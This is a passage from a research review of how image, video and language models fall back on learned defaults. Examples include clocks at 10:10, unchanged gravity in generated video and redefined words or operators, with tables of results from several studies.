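| Qwen Image 3.0 Pro | 27 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Seedream 5 Lite | 18 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 24 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Krea 2 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT 2.5 Flare and Sunburst showed the requested time in every picture from text alone, and did so again in all 18 pictures per condition on Higgsfield. A current generator can therefore learn to follow a written time reliably.

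How often a model draws 10:10 by default poorly predicts whether it will follow a prompt for another time. Seedream 5 Pro drew 24 of 27 clocks at 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, yet drew every requested time correctly when it was given in digits. Five of the 20 models drew fewer than 15 of 27 clocks at 10:10 by default. Two of these, the GPT 2.5 models, always drew the requested time, while the other three never produced a fully correct picture from text.

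One of those three is Ideogram 4.5. It has only a weak tendency to draw 10:10, which appeared on 6 of 27 dials on Magnific and 2 of 54 on Higgsfield, so that tendency is unlikely to be why it fails to follow the instruction. It did much better with the reference, getting 7 of 9 pictures right on Magnific and 17 of 18 on Higgsfield. It can probably draw the angles but lacks the ability to derive them from text.

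Nano Banana Pro led both GENIUS and CF-World on their altered rules, but it does badly on clocks. Given times written in digits, it got no pictures right on Magnific and 3 of 18 on Higgsfield. Success with invented laws evidently doesn't guarantee control over clock hands. Nano Banana 2.1 got 7 of 9 right from digits on Magnific. Small differences mean little with so few pictures per model, but a gap between zero and nine is hard to attribute to luck.

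### What the reference dial proves

MAI Image 2.5 and Seedream 5 Lite went from no correct pictures to nine out of nine when they received the drawing. Both models can therefore draw clock hands at the required angles, so their failures with text don't come from an inability to draw the result, which GENIUS had left open as one possible explanation.

The drawing supplies the angles, so it doesn't show whether these models can work them out from a written time. MAI Image 2.5 may have worked out the correct positions for the hands and then followed its default anyway, or it may never have worked them out. A reference image would fix either failure. A test could separate them by using an object for which the model has no default, such as an unfamiliar instrument with two pointers and letters around its edge. If a model could set the pointers from a written description but still drew clocks at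 10:10, its default for clocks would be the problem.

In six pictures from a pilot study, the requested time appeared as text on the clock, but the hands stayed at 10:10. Seedream 4 4K, for example, wrote 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in the date windows of three watches that all showed 10:10. Cazzaniga takes this as a sign that the model understood the request but could not map it to the hands. This is only a small clue, because a model can copy "2:35" without knowing what it means for a clock.

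The drawing's style may also help. Some models copied its flat, simple look along with the angles, and a plainer dial may be easier to draw or read. Cazzaniga suggests testing the same drawing without hands, which would show how much of the gain comes from the style alone.

Failure with the reference drawing is harder to interpret than success. Even with the drawing, Krea 2 got none of its pictures right, and Flux.2 Max got three of nine right. Either model may be unable to draw the hands at the correct angles, may make little use of reference images, or may default to 10:10 too strongly for the drawing to override it.

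### Giving the model angles instead of words

Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, measured the same default on a different set of generators and trained a model to overcome it. They asked for a range of times, and four models drew 10:10 more often than any other time. It appeared on 26% of the readable clocks from Flux.1, 34% from Stable Diffusion 3.5, 47% from Nano Banana and 48% from Flux.2.

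They then tested four older open models on 48 clock times, with 20 pictures for each time. Fewer than 1% of the clocks had both hands within 6 degrees of the right position, a much stricter standard than Cazzaniga's. The average error per hand was about 90 degrees. A hand pointing in a random direction would have the same average error, and so would a hand that never moved, because the requested times were spread evenly around the dial. The requested time therefore had almost no influence on where the hands pointed.

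Their remedy replaces the written time with the two angles it implies:

θ_hour = 360° × (h + m/60) / 12

θ_minute = 360° × m/60

Here h is the hour, with 12 counted as 0, and m is the minutes. Each angle θ becomes the pair (sin θ, cos θ). The pair is necessary because 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same direction, though the numbers are far apart. A small neural network turns the two pairs into two artificial words in the prompt, one for each hand. The team trained this network together with a small set of extra weights in Stable Diffusion 2.1, using 10,406 clock images. For part of the training, they restricted each artificial word's influence to the area around its own hand. A final stage taught the model not to swap the hands.

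The trained model placed both hands within 6 degrees in 63% to 78% of pictures, depending on which of three automatic readers was used. Three people who read a sample of 100 clocks put the figure at 75%.

A comparison on the same base model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, is more informative about the cause. Accuracy stayed below 1% when the hands were described in words, when their angles were given as plain numbers, and when the model was trained further on clock images with the time written as text. Those images showed 10:10 less often than the average time, so training on them should, if anything, have weakened the default, but it made no measurable difference. The main difficulty for this model therefore seems to have been converting text or numbers into directions on a dial, and a more balanced set of images was not enough to fix it. A larger model with more training might respond differently,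 as the GPT 2.5 results suggest.

The same weakness appears with fractions. When the prompt asked for 25% of a pizza, the older models often drew a whole pizza or a conventional slice. Across all the fractions tested, the amount drawn had practically no correlation with the amount requested. When the prompt gave the angles of the slice's edges, 89.5% of pictures were within 10 percentage points of the requested fraction.

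Like the reference dial, this method does the conversion for the model. It works well if a program can calculate the angles in advance. The fraction version did almost as well on kinds of objects that weren't in its training images. But clocks and fractions each needed separate training, and the method doesn't teach the model to understand a written time.

### The full wine glass

Wine glasses show a similar default, though drawing them requires no conversion from numbers. People rarely photograph a wine glass filled to the brim, and for years image generators drew the glass partly full even when asked to fill it. DALL·E 3, which ChatGPT used until March 2025, was known for this. That month OpenAI replaced it with GPT-4o's image generation. Windows Central's *ChatGPT's new image-generation tool is impressive* reports that a user soon showed that the new tool could fill the glass.

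Other models took longer to generate full wine glasses. In July 2025, Rapidata's *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion to Generate Full Wine Glasses* found that Flux and Gemini 2.5 Flash still failed, while GPT-4o's glasses were almost full and sometimes full to the brim. Changing the wording to "filled to the brim" made no difference.

Rapidata, a company that sells human feedback on AI output, then trained Stable Diffusion to draw full wine glasses. The model drew pairs of pictures, and either people or GPT-4o chose the better one in each pair. After 12,800 pairs, the glasses were much fuller, whether people or GPT-4o had judged them. This approach needs no photographs of full wine glasses, which are scarce for the same reason that the model draws partly filled ones by default.

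In a separate run with a different training method, the model learned to draw full glasses, but the liquid looked more like beer, which usually fills its glass in photographs. So the model could apparently draw a full glass but had trouble combining fullness with wine. This is one informal run on a company blog, but it points to a learned default more directly than a count of failures would.

The best generators can now produce a full glass, though the published evidence is mostly examples, without counts like Cazzaniga's. The prompt is still used as a test. On OpenRouter's *Full wine glass* page, which compares current image models, the prompt specifies white wine level with the rim, in an upright glass seen from eye level. Those details rule out a tilted glass or a high camera angle that would make a partly filled glass look full.

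## Video generators asked for different gravity or bounciness

Researchers can compare the physical constants in a generated video with those in the prompt, just as they can compare the time on a clock in a generated image with the time they requested. For example, they can request Moon gravity and use a program to measure the gravity in the clip from an object's positions over successive frames.

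This test is stricter than CF-World's test of altered laws in still images, where a judge model decides whether a picture fits the altered law. A ball falling along a smooth curve looks natural whether gravity is 7 or 11 metres per second squared (m/s²), so telling the two apart requires measurement.

In most of these tests, the requested gravity or bounciness has little or no detectable effect on the clip. Some models let objects fall too slowly, some barely move them, and one produces a different gravity for each seed, so the models aren't simply defaulting to Earth gravity.

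### Measuring a constant from pixels

An object that falls from rest for a time t covers a distance of ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. After half a second it has fallen 1.2 metres on Earth and 0.2 metres on the Moon. A program can track the object, fit this curve to its positions and solve for g.

Bounciness is even simpler to measure. The coefficient of restitution, e, is the speed just after a bounce divided by the speed just before it. Each bounce reaches e² times the height of the last one, so a ball with e = 0.8 rebounds to 64% of its previous height.

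Measuring gravity, unlike measuring bounciness, requires a scale to convert pixels to metres, and a bare scene gives the model no information about that scale. A single measured value of g is therefore open to dispute. There is much less room to dispute whether the measured value rises when the prompt asks for more gravity, because a fixed scale doesn't change the direction of a trend.

### What each explanation predicts

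In *PHYSWEEP*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested competing explanations of how a generator misses the requested value. Let θ be the constant in the prompt and θ̂ the constant recovered from the clip. If a model follows the prompt, θ̂ = θ.

Under *prior reversion*, the result drifts towards one fixed default, θ₀, such as Earth gravity:

θ̂ = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀

The model follows the request fully when α = 1 and ignores it when α = 0.

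Under *case clamping*, the model follows requests within the range that was common in its training data. Beyond that range, it sticks at the nearest familiar value, θ_edge. For requests above the range, this gives

θ̂ = min(θ, θ_edge)

Neither formula fitted their data, so Khanbayov and Kurban proposed a *seed-conditional default*. The seed z selects the constant, and the request has no effect:

θ̂ = c(z)

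The table shows the gravity, in m/s², that each explanation predicts if the familiar range is 5 to 15. They measured the values for the two seeds in CogVideoX, an open video generator.

| Explanation | Request: 3 | Request: 9.8 | Request: 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model follows the prompt | 3 | 9.8 | 25 |
| Complete reversion to Earth gravity | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Case clamping | 5 | 9.8 | 15 |
| Seed-conditional default, one seed | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
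| Seed-conditional default, another seed | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Case clamping comes from work by Bingyi Kang and colleagues (2024), who trained video generators from scratch on simple two-dimensional scenes. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024), a survey of world models, reports that their larger models reproduced familiar kinds of motion perfectly but broke down on unfamiliar ones. Kang and colleagues concluded that the models imitated similar cases instead of applying a rule. They knew which cases were familiar because they had trained the models, whereas Khanbayov and Kurban used generators that were already trained and had to assume which range was familiar.

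### The PhysWeep experiment

For each test, a program drew the first frame of a scene with a single disc on a plain background. A generator then continued the scene from that frame and a prompt that specified the constant. Five kinds of scene covered six constants:

| Scene | Constant | Familiar values | Unusual values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrown object | Gravity (m/s²) | 5 to 15 | 1.6, 3, 20, 25 |
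| Bouncing ball | Restitution | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.2, 0.35, 0.97 |
| Slide down a slope | Friction | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.01, 0.7, 1.0 |
| Pendulum | Frequency (rad/s) | 2 to 5 | 0.5, 1, 8, 12 |
| Pendulum | Damping | 0.02 to 0.1 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 |
| Weight on a spring | Stiffness (N/m) | 20 to 80 | 5, 10, 200, 400 |

Khanbayov and Kurban tested three open models, LTX-Video, CogVideoX-5B and DynamiCrafter, using at least five seeds for every requested value. They kept a clip only if the physical law explained at least 80% of the variation in the disc's tracked motion.

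In a test on 203 examples from the paper's own simulator, the measuring method recovered a constant that rose almost exactly in step with the true one, with a slope of 1.0001. So if the measured constant stays flat when a generator is asked for different values, the measuring method is not the cause.

Many generated clips contained no motion that the law could describe. The table gives the share of usable clips for familiar values.

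| Generator | Gravity | Friction | Restitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video | 20% | 35% | 5% |
| CogVideoX | 80% | 0% | 5% |
| DynamiCrafter | 64% | 80% | 25% |

The pendulum and spring scenes produced almost no usable clips, partly because the videos were too short to show a full swing. So although the experiment was designed to test six constants, it provides substantial evidence on gravity, some on friction and a little on bounciness.

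### How much the request changed the motion

The slope of the recovered constant against the requested one is 1 if the model follows the prompt and 0 if the prompt has no effect. Five combinations of model and constant had enough usable clips to estimate it:

| Generator and constant | Usable clips | Slope | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video, gravity | 5 | −0.015 | −0.090 to 0.039 |
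| CogVideoX, gravity | 20 | 0.070 | −0.168 to 0.305 |
| DynamiCrafter, gravity | 16 | −0.025 | −0.466 to 0.480 |
| LTX-Video, friction | 7 | −0.464 | −1.751 to 1.097 |
| DynamiCrafter, friction | 16 | 0.521 | −6.185 to 6.850 |

The friction results are uninformative because their intervals include both 0 and 1. The gravity results rule out a faithful response in all three models, but CogVideoX and DynamiCrafter may still respond weakly. Only LTX-Video passed a formal test for having practically no response.

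LTX-Video is also the least useful model for studying learned defaults, because it usually left the disc hanging near its starting point, even when the prompt specified "extremely strong gravity, like Jupiter". Failing to make the disc fall is a more basic problem than following the wrong gravity. The model's slope also varied from −0.26 to 1.38 when Khanbayov and Kurban changed settings such as the disc size, frame rate and guidance strength, so the result is probably less certain than the narrow interval in the table suggests.

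CogVideoX provides better evidence. The disc fell smoothly in most of its clips, and the measured gravity rose by at most about a third of the requested increase. This shortfall also counts against case clamping, which predicts that a model will follow requests within the familiar range.

### What the seed determines

With one seed, CogVideoX produced a gravity of about 11.4 m/s² whether the prompt asked for 5, 7, 9.8, 12 or 15. With another seed, it produced about 7.1 every time. The values varied by only 0.03 with the first seed and 0.2 with the second.

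Averaging over seeds would hide this. The mean of 11.4 and 7.1 is about 9.3, close to Earth's 9.8. If a benchmark reported only this mean, readers could conclude that CogVideoX reverts to roughly Earth gravity, although neither seed produced it. Reporting the spread as well would not help much, because a model that gave random values on every run could have the same mean and spread.

To tell these cases apart, Khanbayov and Kurban calculated the share of the variation that comes from the seed:

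seed index = variance between seeds ÷ (variance between seeds + variance within seeds)

The index is near 1 if each seed has its own stable value and near 0 if the values are random. It was above 0.9 for five of the eight assessable combinations of model and constant. For the other three, including DynamiCrafter's gravity at 0.34, it was between 0.18 and 0.51, so the seed only partly explains those results.

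The calculation must use the same seeds for every requested value. If each request has its own seeds, differences between seeds can look like responses to the prompt. In a simulation of this mistake, a generator that ignored the request had a slope of 1.006, which would look like nearly perfect control.

### Whether this is a new kind of failure

Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that neither prior reversion nor case clamping explains their results. Their conclusion is convincing for gravity in CogVideoX, because a single default value can't be both 11.4 and 7.1.

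Their results for bounciness look much more like prior reversion, since a single default restitution near 1 describes the clips well. Every usable CogVideoX clip had a restitution between 0.97 and 1.00, whatever the prompt requested. DynamiCrafter's values were between 0.99 and 1.00, apart from one physically impossible value that the researchers treated as a fitting error. The seed index is 0.997 for both models, but it compares variation between seeds with variation within them, so it can be high even when both are tiny.

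Their selection rule could not have detected such a default. It accepts prior reversion only if the formula predicts new results clearly better than their average does. When a model reverts completely, the request no longer affects the result, so no formula based on the request can beat the average. A generator that always produced Earth gravity, with slight measurement noise, would therefore fail the test. The verdict of "neither" rules out partial reversion, in which the request still has some influence, but not complete reversion.

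The seed-conditional default may also conflict less with reversion than it seems to, because each seed draws one output from the model's learned distribution. If the model ignores the requested gravity, the same seed and first frame with an almost identical prompt should produce almost the same clip, so values should be stable within each seed.

This doesn't explain why the model fails to follow the request. It may be unable to turn "12 metres per second squared" into movement across the screen, much as many image generators can't turn 2:35 into the angles of clock hands. Or it may be able to make that conversion but still produce a more familiar motion. Running the same seeds with a prompt that doesn't mention gravity would at least show whether the request has any effect. Separating the two causes would also require a control test in which the model has no familiar motion to default to.

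It is also uncertain whether these defaults reflect common footage. A restitution of 0.97 to 1.00 means the ball regains at least 94% of its height after each bounce, which ordinary balls don't do. The models may have learned this bounciness from animations, or it may be an artefact of how they handle a plain disc.

The seed in this experiment sets both the generator's random noise and the disc's starting state in the first frame, so the difference between 11.4 and 7.1 could come partly from that frame. Using one first frame with several noise seeds would settle this. The response to the prompt is flat in either case.

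### Showing the motion instead of describing it

A prompt can also convey gravity through frames. Khanbayov and Kurban gave DynamiCrafter the first and middle frames of the disc's throw, with the disc's height in the middle frame depending on gravity. This should avoid any difficulty with numbers and units.

It didn't help, as every usable clip showed a gravity of about zero, with a slope of 0.017 (confidence interval −0.008 to 0.047). On the incline, the recovered friction stayed near 1.7 or 1.8 while the true value ranged from 0.01 to 1.00. DynamiCrafter's results had varied with text, but it now had one default for each scene. In the thrown-disc scene, the disc didn't fall.

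This result is harder to explain as a misinterpreted number. But it comes from one model that produces only 16 frames, and Khanbayov and Kurban could not run the same test on the other two models.

They also had a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rate 630 clips for physical plausibility. Its ratings were practically unrelated to how well the motion fitted a physical law. It gave 5 out of 5 to a clip that collapsed into noise and 1 out of 5 to a clean fall. A test of one small model with a single prompt is weak evidence about better judges, but it shows why measuring the motion is worthwhile.

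The experiment is limited mainly by its older models and simple scenes. DynamiCrafter dates from 2023, and LTX-Video and CogVideoX both have newer versions. The scenes show a disc on an empty background, which is unlike most footage and may be why so many clips were unusable. Other studies have used newer models and more realistic scenes.

### The default is often weaker than Earth gravity

Video generators usually produce gravity weaker than Earth's by default, so prior reversion would not usually mean a return to Earth gravity. In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) gave six models a realistic first frame of a sports ball held between 0.5 and 4 metres above the ground. The models' average measured gravity ranged from 1.5 to 2.3 m/s², closer to the Moon's 1.6 than to Earth's 9.8. Google's Veo 3 had the highest average, at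 2.27.

To test whether the models were simply showing correct falls in slow motion, Thozhiyoor and colleagues sped up each model's clips by a constant factor. This brought the averages close to Earth gravity, but individual values still varied widely, from 1.8 to 49 m/s² for Wan 5B, a smaller open model.

They then used a test that needs no scale at all. Two identical balls fall from different heights, h₁ and h₂, in the same clip. Their fall times should satisfy

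t₁² / t₂² = h₁ / h₂

Gravity, the size of a metre and the frame rate all cancel out of this relationship, yet all the models plotted deviated from it. In Veo 3's clips, the upper ball took 6.7 frames longer on average than the lower one to fall the same distance. In Wan 5B's clips, it took 4.2 frames less. Two objects in one clip can thus fall as if under different gravity, which no single default constant can explain.

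Thozhiyoor and colleagues suggest several causes, including slow-motion footage in the training data and training that rewards good appearance over correct motion, but they didn't test them separately. They also didn't ask for unusual gravity, so their results cover only the models' defaults. The results do show that researchers looking for reversion should measure each model's default first, because a model asked for Jupiter's gravity may revert to something near the Moon's.

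### Newer models in realistic scenes

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysResponse*, tested whether ten image-to-video models follow requested values of gravity, friction and speed in household scenes, such as a book sliding into a can. To measure gravity, they replayed each scene in a simulator at many settings and found the setting whose motion best matched the generated clip.

The requested gravity again had almost no influence. Within each scene, the rank correlation between requested and recovered gravity was between −0.13 and 0.16 for the ten models. Simulated videos that followed the request scored 0.77 on the same measure. The failure isn't confined to bare discs or to older generators, since the models included recent ones such as MiniMax-H3 and Cosmos3-Nano.

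When the prompt asked for Moon gravity, MiniMax-H3 produced a clip that looks like a clear reversion to Earth gravity. Its motion matched 11.8 m/s², slightly more than Earth gravity. But in six of the ten models, objects covered on average no more than 11% of the distance they should have. As with LTX-Video, this looks more like a failure to generate the event than a reversion to Earth gravity.

Li and colleagues ran every prompt with the same seed. Their results are consistent with a default constant that depends on the seed, but can't show whether a different seed would give a different constant.

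They also used pairs of prompts, close to matched controls, that should have opposite outcomes. In one pair, a fast book tips the can onto a shelf, while a slower one leaves it on the table. A model succeeds only if it gets both clips right. A model that picked each outcome by coin toss would succeed on 25% of pairs, and one that showed the same outcome in both clips would always fail.

Wan2.2-I2V-A14B achieved the best result, 42%, when prompts described the expected outcome as well as the physical values. No model exceeded 12% when prompts gave only the physical values. Describing the visible result seems to help with video, as it did with CF-World's still images, although the two kinds of prompt also differed in style.

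*The Flip Test* (2026) applied a similar idea to first frames, giving 11 video models pairs of frames that differed slightly but should have led to opposite outcomes. On simulated scenes, no model got more than 5.3% of the pairs right, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because the models typically produced the same outcome for both frames. All the models scored 7 to 26 percentage points higher on real scenes.

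In *CRONOS*, Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski (2026) kept the type of event the same while varying the camera position, the surroundings, the object and its colour. They compared the resulting change in video quality with the change caused by a new seed. Moving the camera had a large effect in all the models, although it doesn't alter the physics. For two models, recolouring the object changed the quality at least as much as a new seed did.

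CRONOS doesn't test altered laws, so it can't detect reversion. But it shows that the first frame strongly affects a clip, which makes the shared role of the seed in PhysWeep a concern. It also shows that correct motion is still hard for these models under ordinary conditions. The best of them, MiniMax-H3, passed all the quality checks in 36% of its videos.

Larger models do not always do better. Given a short clip as input, the 2-billion-parameter version of Cosmos2.5 succeeded in 23% of videos and the 14-billion-parameter version in 14%. Begiristain and colleagues note that this agrees with what Kang and colleagues found in simpler scenes, but the comparison covers only two sizes of one model.

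### Requests for impossible events

*T2VPhysBench* (2025) tested ten text-to-video models on 12 laws of physics, then asked them to break those laws, for example by showing an apple in empty space speeding up with no force acting on it. Average scores for these requests were low, between 0.17 and 0.48 out of 1. It isn't clear whether the low scores mean that the models didn't follow the requests.

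The scale was designed for ordinary prompts. Three people rated each video, giving 1 if it fully obeyed the law, 0.5 if it was largely correct, 0.25 if it clearly broke the law and 0 if it failed to show the intended behaviour. According to the paper, the scores mean the same for impossible requests. Taken literally, this means that a model that broke the law as instructed would get 0.25, while one that ignored the instruction and showed normal physics would get 1.

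The paper interprets the low scores both ways. Its abstract states that models often break physical rules when told to, but its discussion of the results treats the same scores as evidence that models can't depict impossible physics. The raters may have taken "intended behaviour" to mean the impossible event, in which case a low score would mean the model failed to depict it.

The ten models averaged 0.31 on ordinary prompts, which asked them to follow the laws of physics, and 0.34 on prompts that asked them to break those laws. If the scale measures obedience to real physics, asking the models to break the laws did not reduce their obedience. But models that already break the laws on ordinary prompts can also produce an impossible event by accident. The experiment is therefore not usable as evidence for or against reversion to normal physics. It would have been usable if it had counted how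 many videos showed the requested event, the normal event or neither.

*Trimming the Long-Tail of Visual World Modeling Evaluation* (2026) found that image and video generators struggle with unconventional and impossible scenarios even when the prompt describes the outcome, so inferring the outcome can't be the only obstacle. The paper suggests that video adds its own difficulty because small errors build up from frame to frame, which would happen even without a competing default.

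### Training on varied physics

If generators ignore requested gravity because their training footage rarely varies it, training them on footage with varied gravity should help. In *PhysEditWorld*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026) created such footage with a game engine. They recorded a player's actions and replayed them in the same scene with the same camera rules, changing only the gravity. They then fine-tuned Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, an open video generator, on 1,530 examples from nine scenes, with the gravity written in each prompt.

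To test the model, they estimated the camera's acceleration as it fell. The units are arbitrary, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Model | 0.25 × Earth gravity | 0.75 × Earth gravity | 10 × Earth gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.0002 | 0.0046 | 0.0009 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.1766 | 0.3983 | 0.6214 |

Before fine-tuning, the camera barely accelerated. Afterwards, it accelerated faster when stronger gravity was requested. Hu and colleagues report that the share of pairs in the right order rose from 33.3% to 100%. The 33.3% appears to be wrong, because two of the three pairs in the first row are in the right order, which is 66.7%.

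The larger problem is that these percentages come from one scene with three gravity settings, which gives only three pairs to compare. Three values in random order would be in the correct order one time in six. The much stronger motion after fine-tuning is unlikely to be due to chance, and a few other examples, including one from a different model, look similar. But the result needs to be repeated over many scenes and seeds to show control of gravity.

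The measured acceleration also increased far too little. It rose 3.5-fold between the lowest and highest gravity settings, which differed 40-fold. The model seems to have learned the direction of gravity's effect better than its size.

Li and colleagues tested the same remedy on a larger scale. They created 72,000 simulated videos of 20 kinds of interaction, fine-tuned the same Wan model on 16 of them, and added a component that encodes the numbers in the prompt. On the four kinds left out of training, the typical error in gravity fell from 140% to between 40% and 69%, depending on the version and prompts. The error in speed fell from 93% to between 13% and 16%.

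These gains are substantial, but some of them probably come from getting objects to move at all. Across all test cases, the original model moved objects only 6% of the correct distance, while the fine-tuned versions moved them 59% and 72%. Success on pairs with opposite outcomes remained at 15% or less. The unseen interactions also used familiar objects and the same range of constants as the training data, so they don't test whether the model can apply gravity values outside that range.

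Varied footage matters because training only on correct footage can replace one default with another. Thozhiyoor and colleagues fine-tuned Wan 5B on only 100 clips of balls falling under Earth gravity, and the average measured gravity rose from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s². The model also improved on pairs of balls and on slopes, which were not in those clips. But the clips did not link different prompts to different gravities, so they did not train the model to follow a request for the Moon's gravity.

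## Language models asked to use redefined words and operators

A video generator asked for Moon gravity can fail to work out how objects should move, or it can fail to draw that motion. A language model asked to use a word in a new sense doesn't have to draw anything, and its whole answer is often one digit or word, so it is easy to see whether it used the new definition or the old one.

Language models from 2022 and 2023 often kept to the old definition, and larger models did so more often than smaller ones on one well-known test. A leading model from late 2026 answers almost every question on that test correctly, but a cheaper current model gets more than a third wrong.

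### Redefining π

In one test question, a language model is told "Redefine π as 462" and then asked for the first digit of π. The correct answer is 4, and the learned default is 3. The question comes from Redefine, one of 11 winning entries in a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) reports the results. Each of Redefine's 1,244 questions has one answer that fits the new definition and one that fits the usual one. The answer a model gives the higher probability counts as its choice, so guessing would score 50%.

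In every family of models tested, the largest model scored lower than the smallest, and more than half of the families ended at or below chance. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to a "strong prior". Larger models have learned the usual meanings more firmly, so they rely less on the prompt.

The smallest models all scored above chance, but they may have done so without following the redefinitions. In another Redefine prompt, the model must treat numbers as text, without calculating, and give the first digit of 998+109. The required answer is 9, and the default answer is 1 because the sum is 1,107. A model too weak to add these numbers can't produce the default answer by calculating, and it might choose 9 because the prompt contains one. Some of the decline with size may therefore come from larger models becoming able to produce the default answer.

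Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the contest's tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version has 540 billion parameters, about twice as many as any model in the contest. On six of the 11 tasks, scores fell as model size increased, then recovered in the largest models. The researchers tentatively suggest that medium-sized models learn an easier competing task, such as applying the usual definition, and that the largest ones learn to ignore it.

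Redefine was not one of the six. The table shows PaLM's accuracy on it, in per cent, by number of parameters.

| Prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| One solved example first | 64.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| One example with written reasoning | 47.8 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 71.4 |

A single solved example raised the largest model's score by 25 points, to 69%, without any change to its weights. The model could therefore use many of the new definitions it had ignored, which suggests that ignoring them was a learned default. But 69% is still closer to chance than to a perfect score, and the smallest model did slightly better with no example.

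The trend has not lasted. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (November 2026), a paper on how language models read documents with special vocabulary, used the same 1,244 questions as a preliminary check. GPT-6-astra answered 99.8% correctly, GPT-5.6-terra 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only 63.0%. The questions have been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on some of them, but that would apply to DeepSeek's model too.

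### Labels with swapped meanings

A prompt can also convey a new meaning through examples. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) gave a model 16 positive and 16 negative texts, all mislabelled, and then a new text to label. A model that followed the examples would call a favourable review "negative". The researchers scored the answers against the ordinary labels, so a score well below 50% meant that the model had adopted the swapped ones.

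OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% accuracy on six classification tasks with ordinary labels and 22.5% with swapped ones, with both scored against the ordinary labels. It therefore followed the swapped labels about three quarters of the time, while small models hardly changed their answers.

So larger models were better at overriding a default here, the opposite of the result on Redefine. The difference may be due to the amount of evidence in the prompt, since Redefine states a new meaning once and this prompt demonstrates one 32 times. Each demonstration should increase k, the factor by which the prompt shifts the odds away from the default. PaLM's improvement on Redefine after one solved example fits this explanation.

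The experiment also had a good control, in which "foo" and "bar" replaced "negative" and "positive". The model still had to learn which label went with which kind of text, but neither label had a relevant meaning to override. Large models did almost as well as with ordinary labels. Small models did much worse, so they may fail with swapped labels partly because they lack the ability to learn new pairings from examples.

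Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM with extra training on tasks written as instructions, gives the clearest evidence of reversion. It learned the foo and bar labels better than PaLM did, by 9.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter version. Yet its accuracy with swapped labels never fell below chance, while PaLM's fell as low as 31%. Since the extra training made the model better at learning arbitrary labels, an inability to learn new labels can't explain why it also became worse at giving up familiar ones.

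### Familiar tasks under unusual conventions

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed one convention in each. In base 9, for instance, 35 + 26 is 62 instead of the 61 it would be in base 10, because 5 + 6 is one nine plus two. The method of adding and carrying is the same in both bases.

Each task came with a comprehension check, a much simpler question that a model could answer correctly only if it had understood the new convention. For base 9, the model had to give the number that comes after a given one. The table shows the percentage accuracy of GPT-4, the strongest of the four models, when prompted to think step by step.

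| Task and change | Usual convention | Altered convention | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition in base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output when lists are numbered from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Logical deduction from premises that defy common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Judging chess openings with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
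| Locating objects when the compass is turned by 180 degrees | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100 |
| Writing code that draws an object upside down | 86.0 | 51.0 | 99.0 |

GPT-4 usually passed the check and then failed the task, so missing the instruction altogether can't explain most of the errors. The chess result is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Some of the altered tasks may simply be harder, but in arithmetic, how common a convention is evidently matters too. Base 8 is further from base 10 than base 9 is, and adding in it is no easier in principle, but it is much more common in computing. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 with step-by-step reasoning and 82.3% without it, compared with 38.6% and 23.4% in base 9.

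That doesn't establish reversion, because models also get less training on rare conventions. Counting how many wrong answers in base 9 were the correct sums in base 10 would help distinguish the two explanations. Examples again made a large difference, with 16 worked sums raising GPT-4's score in base 9 to 88.4%.

The drawing task is the closest to image generation. GPT-4 had to write a short program that drew an object, such as a house or a penguin, without using a built-in command to rotate it. In the altered version, it had to draw the same object upside down. As a comprehension check, it also had to draw a line at the top of the canvas, which belongs at the bottom when the picture is flipped. GPT-4 almost always moved the line but often left the object upright.

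Wu and colleagues also split the objects into those with a usual way up and those without. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's score fell from 89.5% to 44.9% on the first group, but only from 72.1% to 68.6% on the second. Orientation counted towards the score only for the first group, so the second isn't a true prior-free control. The difference still suggests that most of the drop came from objects drawn the wrong way up rather than from unrecognisable drawings. But inverting every part of a penguin is much harder than moving one line, so the upright penguins may reflect a lack of skill as well as a default.

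### Redefined operators in 2026

In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on 30 short questions about logic and digital circuits. Some of the questions redefined an operator or a logic gate. Others left out necessary information or contained a contradiction, and the correct response was to point this out. The paper calls reversion to the usual meaning "semantic override".

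On the redefinitions, Claude and ChatGPT scored 85.7% and Gemini scored 71.4%. These scores fit a set of seven questions, with one error each for Claude and ChatGPT and two for Gemini. Such a small difference is almost no evidence of which model is better.

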